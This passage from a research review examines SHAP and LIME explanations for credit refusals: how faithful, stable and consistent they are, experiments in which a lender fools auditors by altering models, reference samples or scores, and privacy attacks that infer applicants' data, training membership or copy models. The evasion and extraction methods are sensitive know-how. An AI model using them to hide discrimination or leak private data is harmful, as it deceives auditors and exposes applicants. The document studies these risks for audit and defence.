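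The SHAP row covers four of the six SHAP tools. The other two ranked features by the size of their attributions and ignored the sign, and with their lists the complex models approved 15% to 24% of matching applicants. Even when every attribution is correct, ranking by size can present a point in the applicant's favour as a reason for refusing her. In the earlier example of a refusal letter, an old account lowered the applicant's risk by 0.10 in log odds. Had it lowered her risk by 0.28, a ranking by size would have made it the second reason for the refusal.

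A tool can pass the matching test by listing a feature that is only correlated with the real cause, because people who share one tend to share the other. The team therefore also changed the feature most closely correlated with each listed feature, to see whether that lowered risk just as much. Changing the listed feature always had the larger effect for the four SHAP tools, but did so in only 56% of comparisons for the LIME lists.

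Visani, Bagli and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical stability indices for LIME*, suggest why LIME struggles with so many features. LIME's weights depend on distance, but with hundreds of features nearly every synthetic applicant is about equally far from the real one. If *d* features are independent and each follows a bell curve with the same spread, the squared distance *D*² between two random applicants satisfies

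$$\frac{\text{standard deviation of }D^2}{\text{mean of }D^2}=\sqrt{\frac{2}{d}}$$

This ratio is 100% with two features, 14% with 100 and about 6% with 652. When the ratio is low, LIME's line describes applicants in general instead of applicants similar to one person. When Visani and colleagues, most of whom worked for the credit information company CRIF, applied LIME to a tree ensemble with 100 credit variables, almost all the variables came out equally important.

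For the logistic regression, by contrast, changing the features LIME listed reversed more refusals than changing those SHAP listed. This is not very surprising, because the test roughly measures the slopes that LIME estimates, and a logistic regression is linear in log odds.

SHAP beat random choice, but that relative result doesn't prove it found the four most important features. Researchers can get closer to an absolute answer by generating the data themselves. In *Accuracy of Explanations of Machine Learning Models for Credit Decisions* (2022), Andrés Alonso-Robisco and José Manuel Carbó of the Bank of Spain created artificial loan records in which they set how much each feature affected default. They trained models on these records and compared SHAP with permutation importance, which shuffles one feature at a time and measures how much the predictions worsen. SHAP was better at recognising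 the relevant features, although the results varied a lot with the dataset and the model. Their test combines the explainer's errors with the model's, because an explainer can faithfully describe a model that has learned the wrong pattern.

Blattner and colleagues also point out that their models were tested and revised less than a lender's would be. The credit bureau required them to hide the names of some features, so they could not check how a feature is translated into a phrase in a letter.

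### Whether the result repeats

LIME draws new synthetic applicants each time it runs, so two runs on the same person and model can produce different reasons. Visani and colleagues propose two indices to measure this. An analyst runs LIME *m* times, keeping *p* features each time. If *F<sub>a</sub>* is the set of features from run *a*, the Variables Stability Index is the average overlap between pairs of runs:

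$$\text{VSI}=\frac{2}{m(m-1)}\sum_{a<b}\frac{|F_a\cap F_b|}{p}$$

Suppose three runs for one refused applicant give these reasons:

| Run | Features kept |
|---|---|
| 1 | Card use, missed payment, new accounts, enquiries |
| 2 | Card use, missed payment, new accounts, income |
| 3 | Card use, missed payment, income, account age |

Runs 1 and 2 share three features, runs 1 and 3 share two, and runs 2 and 3 share three, so the index is 8/12, or 67%. The second index, the Coefficients Stability Index, covers cases where the features stay the same but their coefficients change. It puts a confidence interval around each coefficient and checks whether the intervals from different runs are compatible.

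Both indices measure repeatability, which is easy to achieve without accuracy. An analyst who fixes the starting point of the random number generator will get the same explanation every time, even if it is wrong. Drawing more synthetic applicants is a better remedy, although halving the random error takes four times as many. TreeSHAP avoids this error because it doesn't sample.

Studies of stability can disagree because they define it differently. Two recent ones used German Credit, a standard public dataset of 1,000 loan applicants. *Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (2026) used an index where higher scores mean more stable explanations. LIME scored 0.79 on a random forest, which averages many separately grown trees, and between 0.64 and 0.71 on three kinds of gradient boosting. SHAP was more stable than LIME overall. *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (2025) found LIME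 more stable, using a different measure where lower is better. LIME scored 0.00 and three versions of SHAP scored 0.03. A lender could cite whichever study favours the tool it already uses. A stability score also means little without a test of faithfulness, since a program that gave every applicant the same four reasons would be perfectly stable.

Explanations should differ between applicants, so variation across applicants does not show that the explanations are unstable. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (Pratama and Tseng, 2026) trained a combination of four tree ensembles and a neural network on a public dataset of 32,581 loan applications, then computed SHAP attributions for 100 applicants. Income raised predicted risk for about half of them and lowered it for the rest, with 53% in the more common direction. The paper describes the sign as unstable and close to a coin flip, but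 a simple scorecard in which higher income always improves the score would produce much the same split. SHAP compares each person with the average, so people with below-average incomes lose points and the rest gain them. Testing stability would require recomputing the attribution for the same applicant.

More worryingly, they also found that small random changes to the inputs, with the strength set to 0.01, moved the predicted probability of default by an average of 7.8 percentage points. If a model is this sensitive, a faithful explanation of it will change too, and smoothing the explanation would only hide the model's sensitivity.

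### When defaults are rare

Most borrowers repay, so a lender's model learns about default from a small minority of its records. Suppose 500 of a lender's 10,000 past loans went to borrowers with very short credit histories. A 20% default rate in that group gives the model 100 defaults to learn from, but a 1% rate gives it only five, and one more would raise the group's estimated risk by a fifth. With so few defaults, retraining on slightly different records can change how the model treats a short history, and the explanations will change with it.

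*Interpretable machine learning for imbalanced credit scoring datasets* (2024), by Yujia Chen, Raffaella Calabrese and Belén Martín-Barragán, tested SHAP and LIME on UK residential mortgages from 2016 to 2020. As the researchers made defaults rarer in the data, both methods' explanations became less stable. Results were similar on two public credit datasets.

This limits what lenders can infer from the other experiments, in which default was fairly common. The default rate was 15% in the FinRegLab test data and 22% in Pratama and Tseng's, and 30% of the applicants in German Credit are bad risks. A prime mortgage lender has far fewer defaults, so it should expect less stable explanations than these studies report and would have to run the tests on its own portfolio.

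### Whether different tools agree

Two lenders could use the same model, refuse the same applicant and still send her different reasons because they bought different explanation software. For each pair of tools, Blattner and colleagues counted how many of the four features the tools had in common and averaged the count over the 3,000 refused applicants. The last row of the table shows the overlap expected between two random lists, 4 × 4 divided by the number of features.

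| Pair of tools | Logistic regression (44 features) | Complex models (652 features) |
|---|---|---|
| Both SHAP, risk-raising attributions | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| Both LIME | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| Both random | 0.4 | 0.02 |

Even the best tools agreed on fewer than two of the four reasons for the complex models. Some of this disagreement is trivial. With 652 features, one tool may select the change in all monthly balances and another the change in store card balances, but a letter could describe both with the same phrase.

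The team therefore sorted the features into 14 categories, such as credit use and severe delinquency. Agreement between the SHAP tools on the complex models then rose from 1.8 to 2.3 of the four reasons. The tools still differed on almost two reasons, so the figures support a weaker claim than Blattner and colleagues' conclusion that grouping and correlation resolve most disagreements among the best tools. Agreement reached 3.1 with only four categories (mortgage, home equity credit line, credit card and everything else), but an applicant would learn very little from a letter that gave "credit card" as a reason.

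SHAP and LIME agree more on which features matter than on their order. In Pratama and Tseng's data, the two methods' overall rankings shared eight of their top ten features but only one of their top three. Owning a home outright ranked first under LIME but eleventh under SHAP. *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* found that LIME shared six of SHAP's top ten features on German Credit.

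Pratama and Tseng's system averages SHAP and LIME scores in the hope that the two methods' errors will cancel out. Pratama and Tseng concede that when two rankings order features differently, the average "is not the consensus of anything". Reporting the features on which both methods agree, without ranking them, would be more defensible, though a US lender still has to identify the principal reasons.

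### The choice of model and features

The reasons for a refusal also depend on which of several reasonable models the lender uses. When the FinRegLab study applied the same SHAP tool to the tree ensemble and the larger neural network, the two lists of reasons for an applicant had 30% of their features in common. For the logistic regression and the small neural network, which used the same 44 features, the figure was 7%. A faithful explainer should report real differences between models, so these results don't count against SHAP. But an applicant whose reasons change after the lender updates its model may wrongly conclude that her finances have changed.

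Choosing which features to record has a similar effect. Pratama and Tseng's data includes a loan grade from A to G, which they describe as partly reflecting the applicant's credit bureau history. Once their model had the grade, it made little direct use of earlier defaults, which came sixteenth out of 17 in the SHAP ranking. In a logistic regression on the same data, however, an earlier default was among the strongest signs of risk. A letter based on the SHAP ranking would describe the model accurately, but it would cite the grade and leave out the default behind it, which is the fact the applicant most needs to know or dispute.

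### How the coding of age changes an explanation

Even with the model and explainer fixed, an analyst can change an explanation by recording a feature differently. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, showed this with census records of 46,144 people in Virginia. They trained a tree ensemble to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, as a stand-in for a lending decision. For one person, age was the most important feature, with an absolute attribution of 0.99. After they divided ages into 12 bands of equal width and replaced each person's age with the median of their band, that figure fell to 0.37 and age dropped to fifth place.

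Grouping ages into bands can change the attribution of age, because the attribution depends on how far the applicant's age is from those of the reference applicants, and banding changes these distances. Hwang and colleagues illustrate this with Ann, a loan applicant aged 30, and three other people aged 40, 50 and 40. Suppose the model adds one point for every year of age, and Ann's education gives her five points fewer than the other three. The analyst divides ages into "under 50" and "50 and over". The median age in the lower band, which includes Ann, is 40.

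| | Exact ages | Banded ages |
|---|---|---|
| Ann's age | 30 | 40 |
| Average age of the other three | 43.3 | 43.3 |
| Attribution of age | −13.3 | −3.3 |
| Attribution of education | −5 | −5 |
| Gap explained | −18.3 | −8.3 |

Age falls from first place to second, although the model still deducts a point for each year Ann is younger. Banding hides most of her disadvantage because it groups her with two older people.

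A validator could detect the change by comparing the attributions' total with the score in the lender's records. In the last row, the attributions now add up to the gap for an imaginary 40-year-old Ann, whose score is ten points higher than the real Ann's. Hwang and colleagues used a looser check, which counts an explanation as faithful if its attributions add up to the same yes-or-no decision as the original. That check would miss the change, because Ann is refused whether she falls short by 18 points or by eight.

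The largest shifts in the study, of up to 20 places, come from separate tests in which Hwang and colleagues also retrained the model on banded ages. The explanation changes in these tests partly because the retrained model can no longer distinguish people within a band, so age matters less and other features may matter more. The data had only eight original features, but the team split categories into separate yes-or-no columns, which made shifts of 20 places possible. Many of these columns may have tiny attributions, so a fall of 20 places can exaggerate the change in attribution. When age had originally ranked first, it often dropped by three to five places.

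An honest analyst might band ages to make a chart easier to read or because scorecards traditionally group values this way, but a dishonest one could try several groupings and keep the one that makes age look least important. Hwang and colleagues automated this search without changing the model, and the resulting explanations still matched the original decision for at least 88% of people. Honest and dishonest analysts who chose the same bands would produce identical files, so an auditor could not infer intent from the explanation. But the auditor could require the explainer to use exactly the same inputs as the deployed model, which would rule out Ann's case whatever the analyst's motive. If the deployed model also uses banded ages, the explanation is faithful, and the auditor has to judge whether the bands are reasonable.

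### What this means for a letter with four reasons

A carefully built SHAP tool can find features that counted against an applicant, but the evidence doesn't support presenting four of them as the four main reasons. If the model had hundreds of features, another good tool would probably replace about half the list. The list also leaves a good deal out. In Pratama and Tseng's model, which had only 17 input columns, the top four accounted for an average of 72% of an applicant's total absolute attribution. For a typical applicant, it took six features to reach 80%.

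An applicant who acts on the four reasons for her refusal, for example by paying off a card, may be refused again. In the FinRegLab test, changing the four features reversed at most 15% of refusals by the complex models. Blattner and colleagues also asked the companies for changes that would get each applicant approved within a year. For the tree ensemble, the companies proposed an average of 62 changes per applicant, which would have secured approval for 36% of applicants. One company reached 98%, but with an average of 235 changes. For about a third of applicants, the proposed changes involved none of the features that the same company had given as reasons for the refusal.

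Lenders can make the letter more dependable by grouping related features before ranking them, using the sign of each attribution, and keeping the explainer's settings and feature coding the same for all applicants. They also need to check the wording, especially if a language model writes it. Pratama and Tseng gave attributions to Phi-2, a small model with 2.7 billion parameters, and examined its explanation for a 34-year-old who earned $92,000 and wanted to borrow the same amount for a business venture. Phi-2 listed the applicant's age, income and venture plans as sources of risk, although the attributions showed that all three had lowered the predicted risk. It omitted the loan amount, which had raised the risk most. This is a single case with a model far weaker than current ones, so it can't be used to estimate how often such errors occur. But a lender could catch them automatically by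 comparing each stated reason with the sign of its attribution before sending the letter.

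## Experiments in which a lender hides discrimination from SHAP and LIME

An analyst can make age look less important just by grouping ages into bands. Researchers have also tested whether a company could deliberately hide its use of sex, race or age from someone checking its model with SHAP or LIME. *Fairwashing* (2019) introduced the term for presenting an unfair model as fair by manipulating its explanation. In its demonstration, a dishonest company picks its explanation from a set of simple models that all imitate the black box but look fairer. Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, found that such an explanation could also justify later decisions about other people, and that the manipulation carried over to other black-box models. They therefore expect fairwashing to be hard to detect.

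In all the experiments on SHAP and LIME, researchers played the dishonest company and altered the model, the reference data, the scores or the records. So the success rates don't measure how many firms hide discrimination this way.

### Altering the model

In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) built models that apply one rule to real people and another to the synthetic ones that explainers create. Their lending experiment used the German Credit dataset, with 10% of its 1,000 applicants held out for testing. The model classified real applicants by sex alone, but was meant to make the explainer rank an innocuous feature, the loan rate as a percentage of income, as the most important.

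| | Model built to mislead LIME | Model built to mislead SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations that ranked the innocuous feature first | 91% | 85% |
| Decisions that matched those of the openly biased model | 100% | 80% |

The second row matters because a disguise is useless to the lender if it stops the discrimination. Misleading LIME changed none of the lender's decisions, while misleading SHAP changed one in five. With only about 100 test applicants, the difference between 91% and 85% could be due to chance, but results on two criminal-justice datasets also suggest that LIME is easier to mislead. The innocuous feature came first in every LIME explanation on both datasets, and in 84% and 100% of the SHAP explanations. When the researchers used two innocuous features instead of one, the protected characteristic was displaced from first place in only 67% and 71% of SHAP explanations. They explain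 this by local accuracy, the requirement that SHAP's attributions add up to the whole gap, which tends to spread them over several features.

The SHAP results don't support the stronger claim in the paper's introduction that neither method flagged the protected characteristic as important for any test case.

First place is also a narrow measure of success. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) repeated the experiment, and in one test on criminal-justice data, race came first in just 4% of the SHAP explanations of a manipulated model. But it came second in 40.5% and third in 9.5%, so anyone reading the top three features would have seen race more than half the time. Even someone who looked only at first place would probably notice after enough cases. If race comes first in 4% of explanations, the chance of seeing it there at least once in 50 randomly chosen explanations is

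$$1-0.96^{50}\approx 87\%$$

An applicant sees one explanation, whereas an examiner can ask for hundreds.

The basic effect is reproducible. *SHLIME* (Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues, 2025) replicated one of the criminal-justice experiments. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) simulated the attack on all three datasets, although a check that used only real applicants scored the true explanation above the false one every time. Both papers reused the original data, so they don't show that the effect would be as strong at a modern lender.

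A company would also need to know which explainer the auditor planned to use. In Slack and colleagues' tests, models built to mislead LIME did not mislead SHAP, and models built to mislead SHAP had mixed success against LIME. Changing the settings of a single explainer helped the auditor much less. Manipulating LIME, for example, worked equally well across a wide range of kernel widths.

### Choosing the reference data

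Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues (2022), in *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling*, left the model alone and altered the selection of real people who served as reference data. Their imaginary auditor already knows that the model gives one group lower scores than another. The company replies that legitimate differences between the groups explain the gap. To test this claim, the auditor computes SHAP attributions for members of the disadvantaged group, with the other group as reference data, and averages them. The averages, written Φ, divide the gap between the groups among the features:

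$$\sum_{i=1}^{d}\Phi_i=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid\text{disadvantaged}\bigr]-\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid\text{advantaged}\bigr]$$

Suppose women score 20 points lower on average and SHAP assigns 10 of those points to sex. If the company cuts that attribution by 90%, sex appears to account for one point and the other features for 19. The gap is still 20 points, but the auditor may now accept that income and debt explain nearly all of it.

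The researchers tried this on four datasets, with models that they had trained in the ordinary way and not designed to discriminate.

| What the model predicted | Protected characteristic | Gap in average score | Median fall in the characteristic's attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a defendant would reoffend | Race | 0.11–0.12 | About 90% |
| Whether a Portuguese bank's customer would open a term deposit | Age | 0.10–0.11 | About 90% |
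| Whether a person earned over $50,000 | Sex | 0.19–0.20 | About 50% |
| Whether a community had below-median violent crime | Share of white residents | 0.50–0.54 | About 50% |

The falls are relative, so a 90% fall may be a small change if the original attribution was small. In one example from the income data, however, sex had the largest negative attribution before the manipulation and the sixth largest afterwards. None of the four datasets is about lending. The Portuguese data come from a bank, but they concern the marketing of savings products.

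The auditor's statistical tests consistently failed to detect the manipulation. They compared the scores of the people in the company's sample with the scores of everyone in the same group, and raised a false alarm on no more than 5% of honest samples. They missed the manipulation because the simulated company knew which tests the auditor would run and chose its sample to pass them. The auditor also had everyone's scores but not their other features, so it could not check whether incomes or debts in the sample were unusual. This manipulation depends on the lender choosing the sample, which it cannot do if an examiner draws the sample from the lender's full records.

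### Altering scores and identities

In *Fooling SHAP with Output Shuffling Attacks*, Yuan and Dasgupta (2024) reassigned a model's finished scores from some applicants to others according to sex. They had in mind a distributor who sits between the model's developer and its user and has no access to the training data. This is realistic in finance, where many firms buy models from other companies. On the German Credit dataset, how visible sex was in the SHAP values depended on how many scores could be altered.

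| Scores open to alteration | Sex ranked first | Sex ranked second | Sex ranked third |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 67.1% | 7.4% | 13.4% |
| Top 15% only | 1.7% | 25.8% | 13.7% |

The lighter manipulation nearly removed sex from first place, but it might not affect who gets a loan. It would change approvals only at a lender that accepts fewer than 15% of applicants. If a lender approves the best 70%, for example, everyone in the top 15% gets a loan however their scores are rearranged. The manipulation could still give women worse interest rates or lower credit limits, if those depend on the score.

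Yuan and Dasgupta also prove that Shapley values, as they define them, can't detect such reassignments, because an average stays the same when scores change places. The proof treats the scores as one batch, whereas a lender that scores applicants one at a time would have to keep track of earlier applicants. In practice, the SHAP software did detect the heavier reassignments. On university admissions data, LIME gave the protected feature a larger attribution than SHAP did as the manipulation grew heavier. But LIME was easier to mislead in Slack and colleagues' experiments, so neither explainer is safer against every kind of manipulation.

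Khan and Khan (2026), in *The Unseen Hand*, altered the records by changing which person's identity went with which score. On a diabetes dataset, SHAP's attribution for sex fell to almost zero. For German Credit, they report only how the gap in favourable outcomes between men and women changed. With a logistic regression, the gap shrank from 0.09 to between −0.03 and 0.08. But with a neural network, five of the six versions of the manipulation widened the gap from its original −0.06, in one case to −0.14. The test set had 200 applicants, of whom roughly 60 would have been women, so one decision could move the women's rate by more than one and a half percentage points.

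If a real lender used the altered scores to decide who gets a loan, a smaller gap would mean that outcomes had actually become more equal. If it altered only the file it gave the auditor, it would be falsifying its records, and an examiner could find out by comparing the file with the loans the lender made.

### Outcomes that remain visible

A lender that judged applicants by sex alone, like the model in Slack and colleagues' experiment, would approve everyone of one sex and nobody of the other, so an examiner could detect the discrimination from approval rates alone. The version that misled SHAP changed a fifth of the decisions, which would not have been enough to hide the gap. If the test group had the same mix as the full dataset, 69% men and 31% women, and every changed decision had favoured the refused sex, the approval rates would still have differed by at least 35 percentage points.

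Such a lender would also lose money by turning away good customers. A more plausible lender would use income, debt and payment history, and lower women's scores slightly. That bias would be harder to see in the approval rates, but the lender would also have a smaller attribution for sex to hide. Slack and colleagues did not test this case, so their 91% and 85% can't be used as estimates for it.

Laberge and colleagues' experiment is closer to a real dispute because the company admits the gap and argues about its cause. That argument matters more in the United States now that federal enforcement of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act no longer covers disparate impact.

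### The data and the auditor's access

German Credit has been public since 1994 and is far smaller than the credit bureau dataset that Blattner and colleagues used. It isn't obvious whether larger datasets would help the lender or the auditor. Slack and colleagues found that their manipulation worked only if the model could tell real people from synthetic ones reasonably well. Modern credit files might make this easier, since mismatched fields, such as a utilisation that contradicts the balance, would reveal synthetic applicants. But an auditor with more records can also compare more outcomes and check more explanations.

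The experiments also assume that the person being deceived has unusual access to the model. Slack and colleagues' auditor can submit any number of synthetic applicants to it but can't read its code. Refused applicants can neither submit synthetic applicants nor read the code, so the experiments are mainly relevant to examiners, outside auditors and banks that buy models from suppliers.

*Adversarial Multiplicity* (Chou, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) describes what auditors can detect at different levels of access. The study concerns manipulated decisions, not attributions, but the distinctions apply here too. Auditors cannot detect manual edits to a trained model by submitting test cases, but they can by inspecting the training data and code. That inspection would presumably also reveal a model with separate rules for real and synthetic applicants.

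Access to the code doesn't help an auditor if the company trained many ordinary models and kept the one that suited it. Chou and colleagues looked for alternatives among models whose error was within 1% of the error of the model an honest analyst would have chosen. At least one alternative reversed the decision for 12.8% of applicants in a home-equity dataset and 48.5% in German Credit. To catch this selection, an auditor would need a plan for the model search that the company had registered in advance. Chou and colleagues found no requirement to register one in any field they reviewed, including credit scoring.

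*X Hacking* (2024) describes an analyst who tries different combinations of reasonable choices, such as the type of model or the treatment of missing values, until SHAP no longer ranks an awkward feature near the top. The explanation may still be faithful to the chosen model, which makes this practice harder to prove than the manipulations in the other experiments.

### Proxies

US lenders generally may not use race as an input to a credit model, and a validator could catch a lender that did by reading the list of inputs, without running SHAP. The experiments mostly hide the influence of a protected characteristic that is on that list, but the practical danger in lending comes from proxies for such characteristics.

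Suppose a scorecard deducts 50 points from anyone who lives in a certain area, where 60% of a lender's Black applicants and 10% of its white applicants live. The deduction lowers the average score of Black applicants by 25 points relative to white applicants. Differences in income and debt lower it by another 15. The table shows how interventional SHAP would divide the 40-point gap, and what an auditor would see if the lender cut the area's attribution by 90%.

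| | Faithful explanation | Manipulated explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 0 | 0 |
| Area | −25 | −2.5 |
| Income and debt | −15 | −37.5 |
| Total gap | −40 | −40 |

Race gets zero in both columns because the scorecard doesn't use it. An auditor who looks only at race would clear the lender even if the explanation were faithful. The faithful explanation does point to the area, but the auditor still has to recognise it as a proxy and decide whether the lender had a legitimate reason to use it. Popoola and Sheppard (2026) argue in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* that post hoc explanations can never certify that a model's reasoning is fair. The proxy example supports this claim even without manipulation. An explanation can still be useful as a lead, since a lender has little reason to fake an attribution that makes it look worse.

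The manipulated column is hypothetical. Yuan and Dasgupta leave proxies to future work, and the other experiments on German Credit hid sex itself. The techniques aren't mathematically restricted to protected characteristics, so a lender could in principle use them to hide a postcode. The lender would have one advantage, because the auditor may not know which feature to look for. But information about race is often spread over several features, such as the area, the applicant's school and the type of previous lender. The lender would have to hide all of them, whereas Laberge and colleagues' main results come from hiding one at a time.

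## Experiments on what explanations reveal to outsiders

Even when a lender is honest and its explanations are faithful, a recipient can use them to learn things the lender meant to keep private. Researchers have tested whether outsiders can use explanations to work out an applicant's income or debts, discover whose records trained the model, or build a copy of it.

### Recovering an applicant's details

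An attribution carries information about the applicant's input. In a linear model, interventional SHAP multiplies a feature's weight by the difference between the applicant's value and the reference average, so anyone who knows the weight and the average can work backwards from the attribution to the input. If a scorecard awards half a point for every $1,000 of income and the reference applicants earn $60,000 on average, an attribution of −15 points for income means the applicant earns $30,000. *SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026), a review of 25 studies of such attacks, cites work by Toma and Kikuchi showing that exact Shapley values let an outsider recover the inputs of a linear regression without error.

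The applicant already knows her own income, so the danger arises when someone else sees her explanation without her application. A lender might send explanations to another company for analysis, or a customer might post one online.

In *Feature Inference Attack on Shapley Values*, Luo, Jiang and Xiao (2022) tested whether outsiders could infer private features from explanations of black-box models, using explanation software from Google, Microsoft and IBM. Their six real datasets included the records of 30,000 credit card customers, a bank's marketing data and an insurer's customer data. After 100 queries, a simulated outsider with data on similar people could estimate private features with an average error of about 10% of each feature's range. An outsider without such data could estimate roughly 30% of the features or more, with an average error of 14%. For an income that can lie anywhere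 between $0 and $200,000, a 10% error is $20,000. An estimate with that error is too imprecise for identity theft but can still distinguish a low earner from a high one.

On the credit card data, the second outsider's "success rate" after 100 queries was 59% for a neural network and 47% for gradient boosting. This is the share of features for which the method returned any estimate, whether or not it was close.

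The features that matter most to a model are generally the easiest to recover. For the neural network on the credit card data, the first outsider's average error was 6% of the range for the feature most correlated with the model's output, and 28% for a feature barely correlated with it. The inputs behind the main reasons for a refusal are therefore likely to be among the most exposed.

LIME revealed much less than Shapley values did. On census records used to predict income, the average error was 0.077 with Shapley values and 0.188 with LIME, compared with 0.193 for random guesses. But Luo and colleagues designed their method for Shapley values, so another method might extract more from LIME.

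Explanations can also expose traits that the model never received. According to Oksuz and colleagues, Duddu and Boutet inferred race or sex from explanations even after removing those traits from the model's inputs and training data. Across four datasets, they had more success with explanations than with the model's predictions. Other features act as proxies for the removed traits, so a lender that deletes race from its data may still disclose it through those features' attributions.

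### Discovering whose records trained the model

Membership inference is an attempt to find out whether a person's record was in a model's training data. If the model belongs to a lender, a person whose record was in the data has probably borrowed from that lender. *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (Shokri, Strobel and Zick, 2019) studied membership inference mainly with gradient explanations, which report how fast the output changes as each input changes slightly. A model that has memorised its training records tends to predict them with higher confidence, so their gradients are smaller and vary less between features. Half of the records in each test came from the training data, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

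The attack did better than random guessing on 197,324 shoppers with 600 features each and on 67,330 Texas hospital stays with 6,170 features. It failed on the census income data and on records of diabetic patients, which both have far fewer features. Memorisation probably explains much of the difference. The shopper model correctly classified 100% of its training records but only 75% of new ones, whereas the income model scored 85% on both. A lender that prevents its model from memorising old loans should therefore reduce this risk.

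With LIME, the attack did no better than guessing on the shopper and hospital data. These experiments were smaller, and the gradient attack also failed on the shopper data, so only the hospital result suggests that LIME is safer. Shokri and colleagues suspect that LIME protects training records because it queries the model on synthetic inputs unlike the training data. They consider this a flaw, because a faithful explanation of a model that has memorised its data should reflect the memorisation.

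SHAP was not among their methods, but a master's dissertation has since tested TreeSHAP on payment card fraud. Gul and Homayounvala (2026), in *Mitigating Explanation Leakage in Financial Fraud Detection Systems*, trained a tree ensemble on transactions and then a second model to recognise training records from their SHAP values. The second model classified 61.67% of 1,200 explanations correctly. This is close to a worst case, because they tuned the fraud model to overfit and gave the attacker examples labelled as in or out of the training data. They also didn't run the attack on the fraud scores alone, so the experiment can't show how much SHAP revealed beyond the scores.

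Counterfactual explanations have produced a similarly modest result on credit data. Oksuz and colleagues report a test by Pawelczyk and others on HELOC, a dataset about home-equity credit. When the attack wrongly flagged 1% of people outside the training data, it correctly flagged 5.13% of those inside. How far anyone could trust a flag depends on π, the share of candidates whose records were really used:

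$$P(\text{in training data}\mid\text{flagged})=\frac{0.0513\,\pi}{0.0513\,\pi+0.01\,(1-\pi)}$$

A flag would be right 84% of the time if half the candidates were in the data, but only 5% of the time if 1% were. Several of Pawelczyk's tests on other datasets came close to chance.

### Copying the model

A competitor with a copy of a lender's model could avoid the cost of developing its own, and a fraudster could use a copy to look for applications the lender would approve. Researchers usually measure a copy by its agreement with the original, the share of cases in which both make the same decision.

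Some types of explanation make a model much easier to copy. According to Oksuz and colleagues, a single gradient explanation reveals every weight of a linear model. They also report that counterfactuals helped researchers build a copy that reached about 93% agreement with the original on the census income data, using 1,000 queries.

The evidence on SHAP and LIME is weaker. An earlier method by Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, Autolycus, uses either explainer to choose its next queries, and it copied several simple models with few queries. *CUTPURSE* (Magara, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) investigated which part of the explanation helped with copying. LIME ranks the features, and by default it also sorts each numeric feature into bins, such as incomes from $30,000 to $45,000, and reveals the bin edges. The table gives the average agreement over five types of model, with at most 1,000 queries.

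| Method of choosing queries | Census income data | Crop data |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice of features, no explanations | 79.5% | 50.9% |
| LIME's ranking only | 80.0% | 49.2% |
| LIME's ranking and bin edges | 80.4% | 77.5% |
| Cutpurse, no explanations | 84.3% | 82.3% |

The ranking hardly mattered, but the bin edges helped a great deal on the crop data, where every feature is numeric. These edges are quartiles of the reference data, so a copier with similar data can estimate them. Cutpurse, the researchers' own method, does this and also searches for the boundary between decisions. SHAP's rankings were no more useful. Choosing features by SHAP instead of at random changed agreement by an average of −0.16 percentage points (95% interval −1.77 to +1.35) over 30 combinations of dataset and model type.

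These results weaken the claim that SHAP and LIME make a model easier to copy, at least when the copier uses them to choose which features to vary. But they give lenders little reassurance, because Cutpurse copied the models without any explanations. It was, however, given the type of model, probabilities as well as decisions, and realistic starting data. None of the six datasets was about credit.

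### Applicants who change what they report

*Strategic Classification* (2015) notes, with credit scoring in mind, that organisations often keep their criteria secret for fear that people will exploit them. It defines gaming as using methods that break no rules but give someone an unintended advantage. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2019) distinguishes gaming, which changes the model's decision but not the true outcome, from improvement, which changes both. Misreporting has the same effect as gaming but involves a false statement.

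| What the applicant does | Effect on her record | Effect on her chance of repaying |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement: pays off card debt from higher earnings | Uses a smaller share of her card limits | Rises |
| Gaming: gets her card limits raised but owes the same | Uses a smaller share of her card limits | Stays the same |
| Misreporting: overstates her income | Shows a higher income | Stays the same |

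A model whose only input is the share of card limits in use would reward the first two actions equally. A faithful explanation would also treat them alike, because it describes what the model responds to rather than what makes people repay.

People may not exploit explanations very well. *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification* (2024) found in a user study that most participants responded sub-optimally when they saw how important each feature was. The paper models people who misjudge these weights and so put too much effort into some features and too little into others. A user study can't establish how often real loan applicants improve, game the model or lie.

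The FinRegLab experiment suggests another limit, since changing the four features listed as reasons seldom reversed a refusal by the complex models. False values affect a model's output in the same way as true ones, so an applicant who changed only those four features would usually be refused again, whether they had lied about them or really improved them.

Secrecy is also a poor remedy for misreporting. A lender can check a stated income against payslips without hiding that income matters, and withholding the reason also prevents honest applicants from improving. Designing the model to resist every change has a similar drawback. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* warns that methods which don't separate gaming from improvement can produce overly conservative models. It also notes that the label "gaming" often expresses a moral judgement. Asking for a higher card limit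 is legal, and some researchers regard such moves as a legitimate way for people to have some control over decisions about them.

### The cost of protecting private information

To contest a refusal, an applicant needs to know which facts counted against her, how much they counted and what would have changed the decision. Attributions and counterfactuals supply these details, but attributions can also expose her finances to anyone who obtains the report, and counterfactuals can help someone copy the model. Several experiments have measured what happens when a lender gives less detail, adds noise or limits queries.

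#### Coarser and fewer reasons

Luo and colleagues rounded the Shapley values to five, ten or 20 possible values per feature. This hampered the outsider who had no data but hardly affected the one who did. Even with five values per feature, a model with 23 features can produce 5<sup>23</sup>, or about 12 million billion, different explanations, so each applicant's is still likely to be unique. A typical US refusal letter reveals far less than the reports in these experiments, because there are only 8,855 ways to choose four reasons from 23 when they are listed without numbers or order. But it also gives the applicant much less to contest.

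Releasing fewer attributions protects only the features left out. When Luo and colleagues released attributions for only the most important fifth of the features in the bank marketing data, the average error in inferring those features was 0.055. When they released all the attributions, the average error across all features was 0.064.

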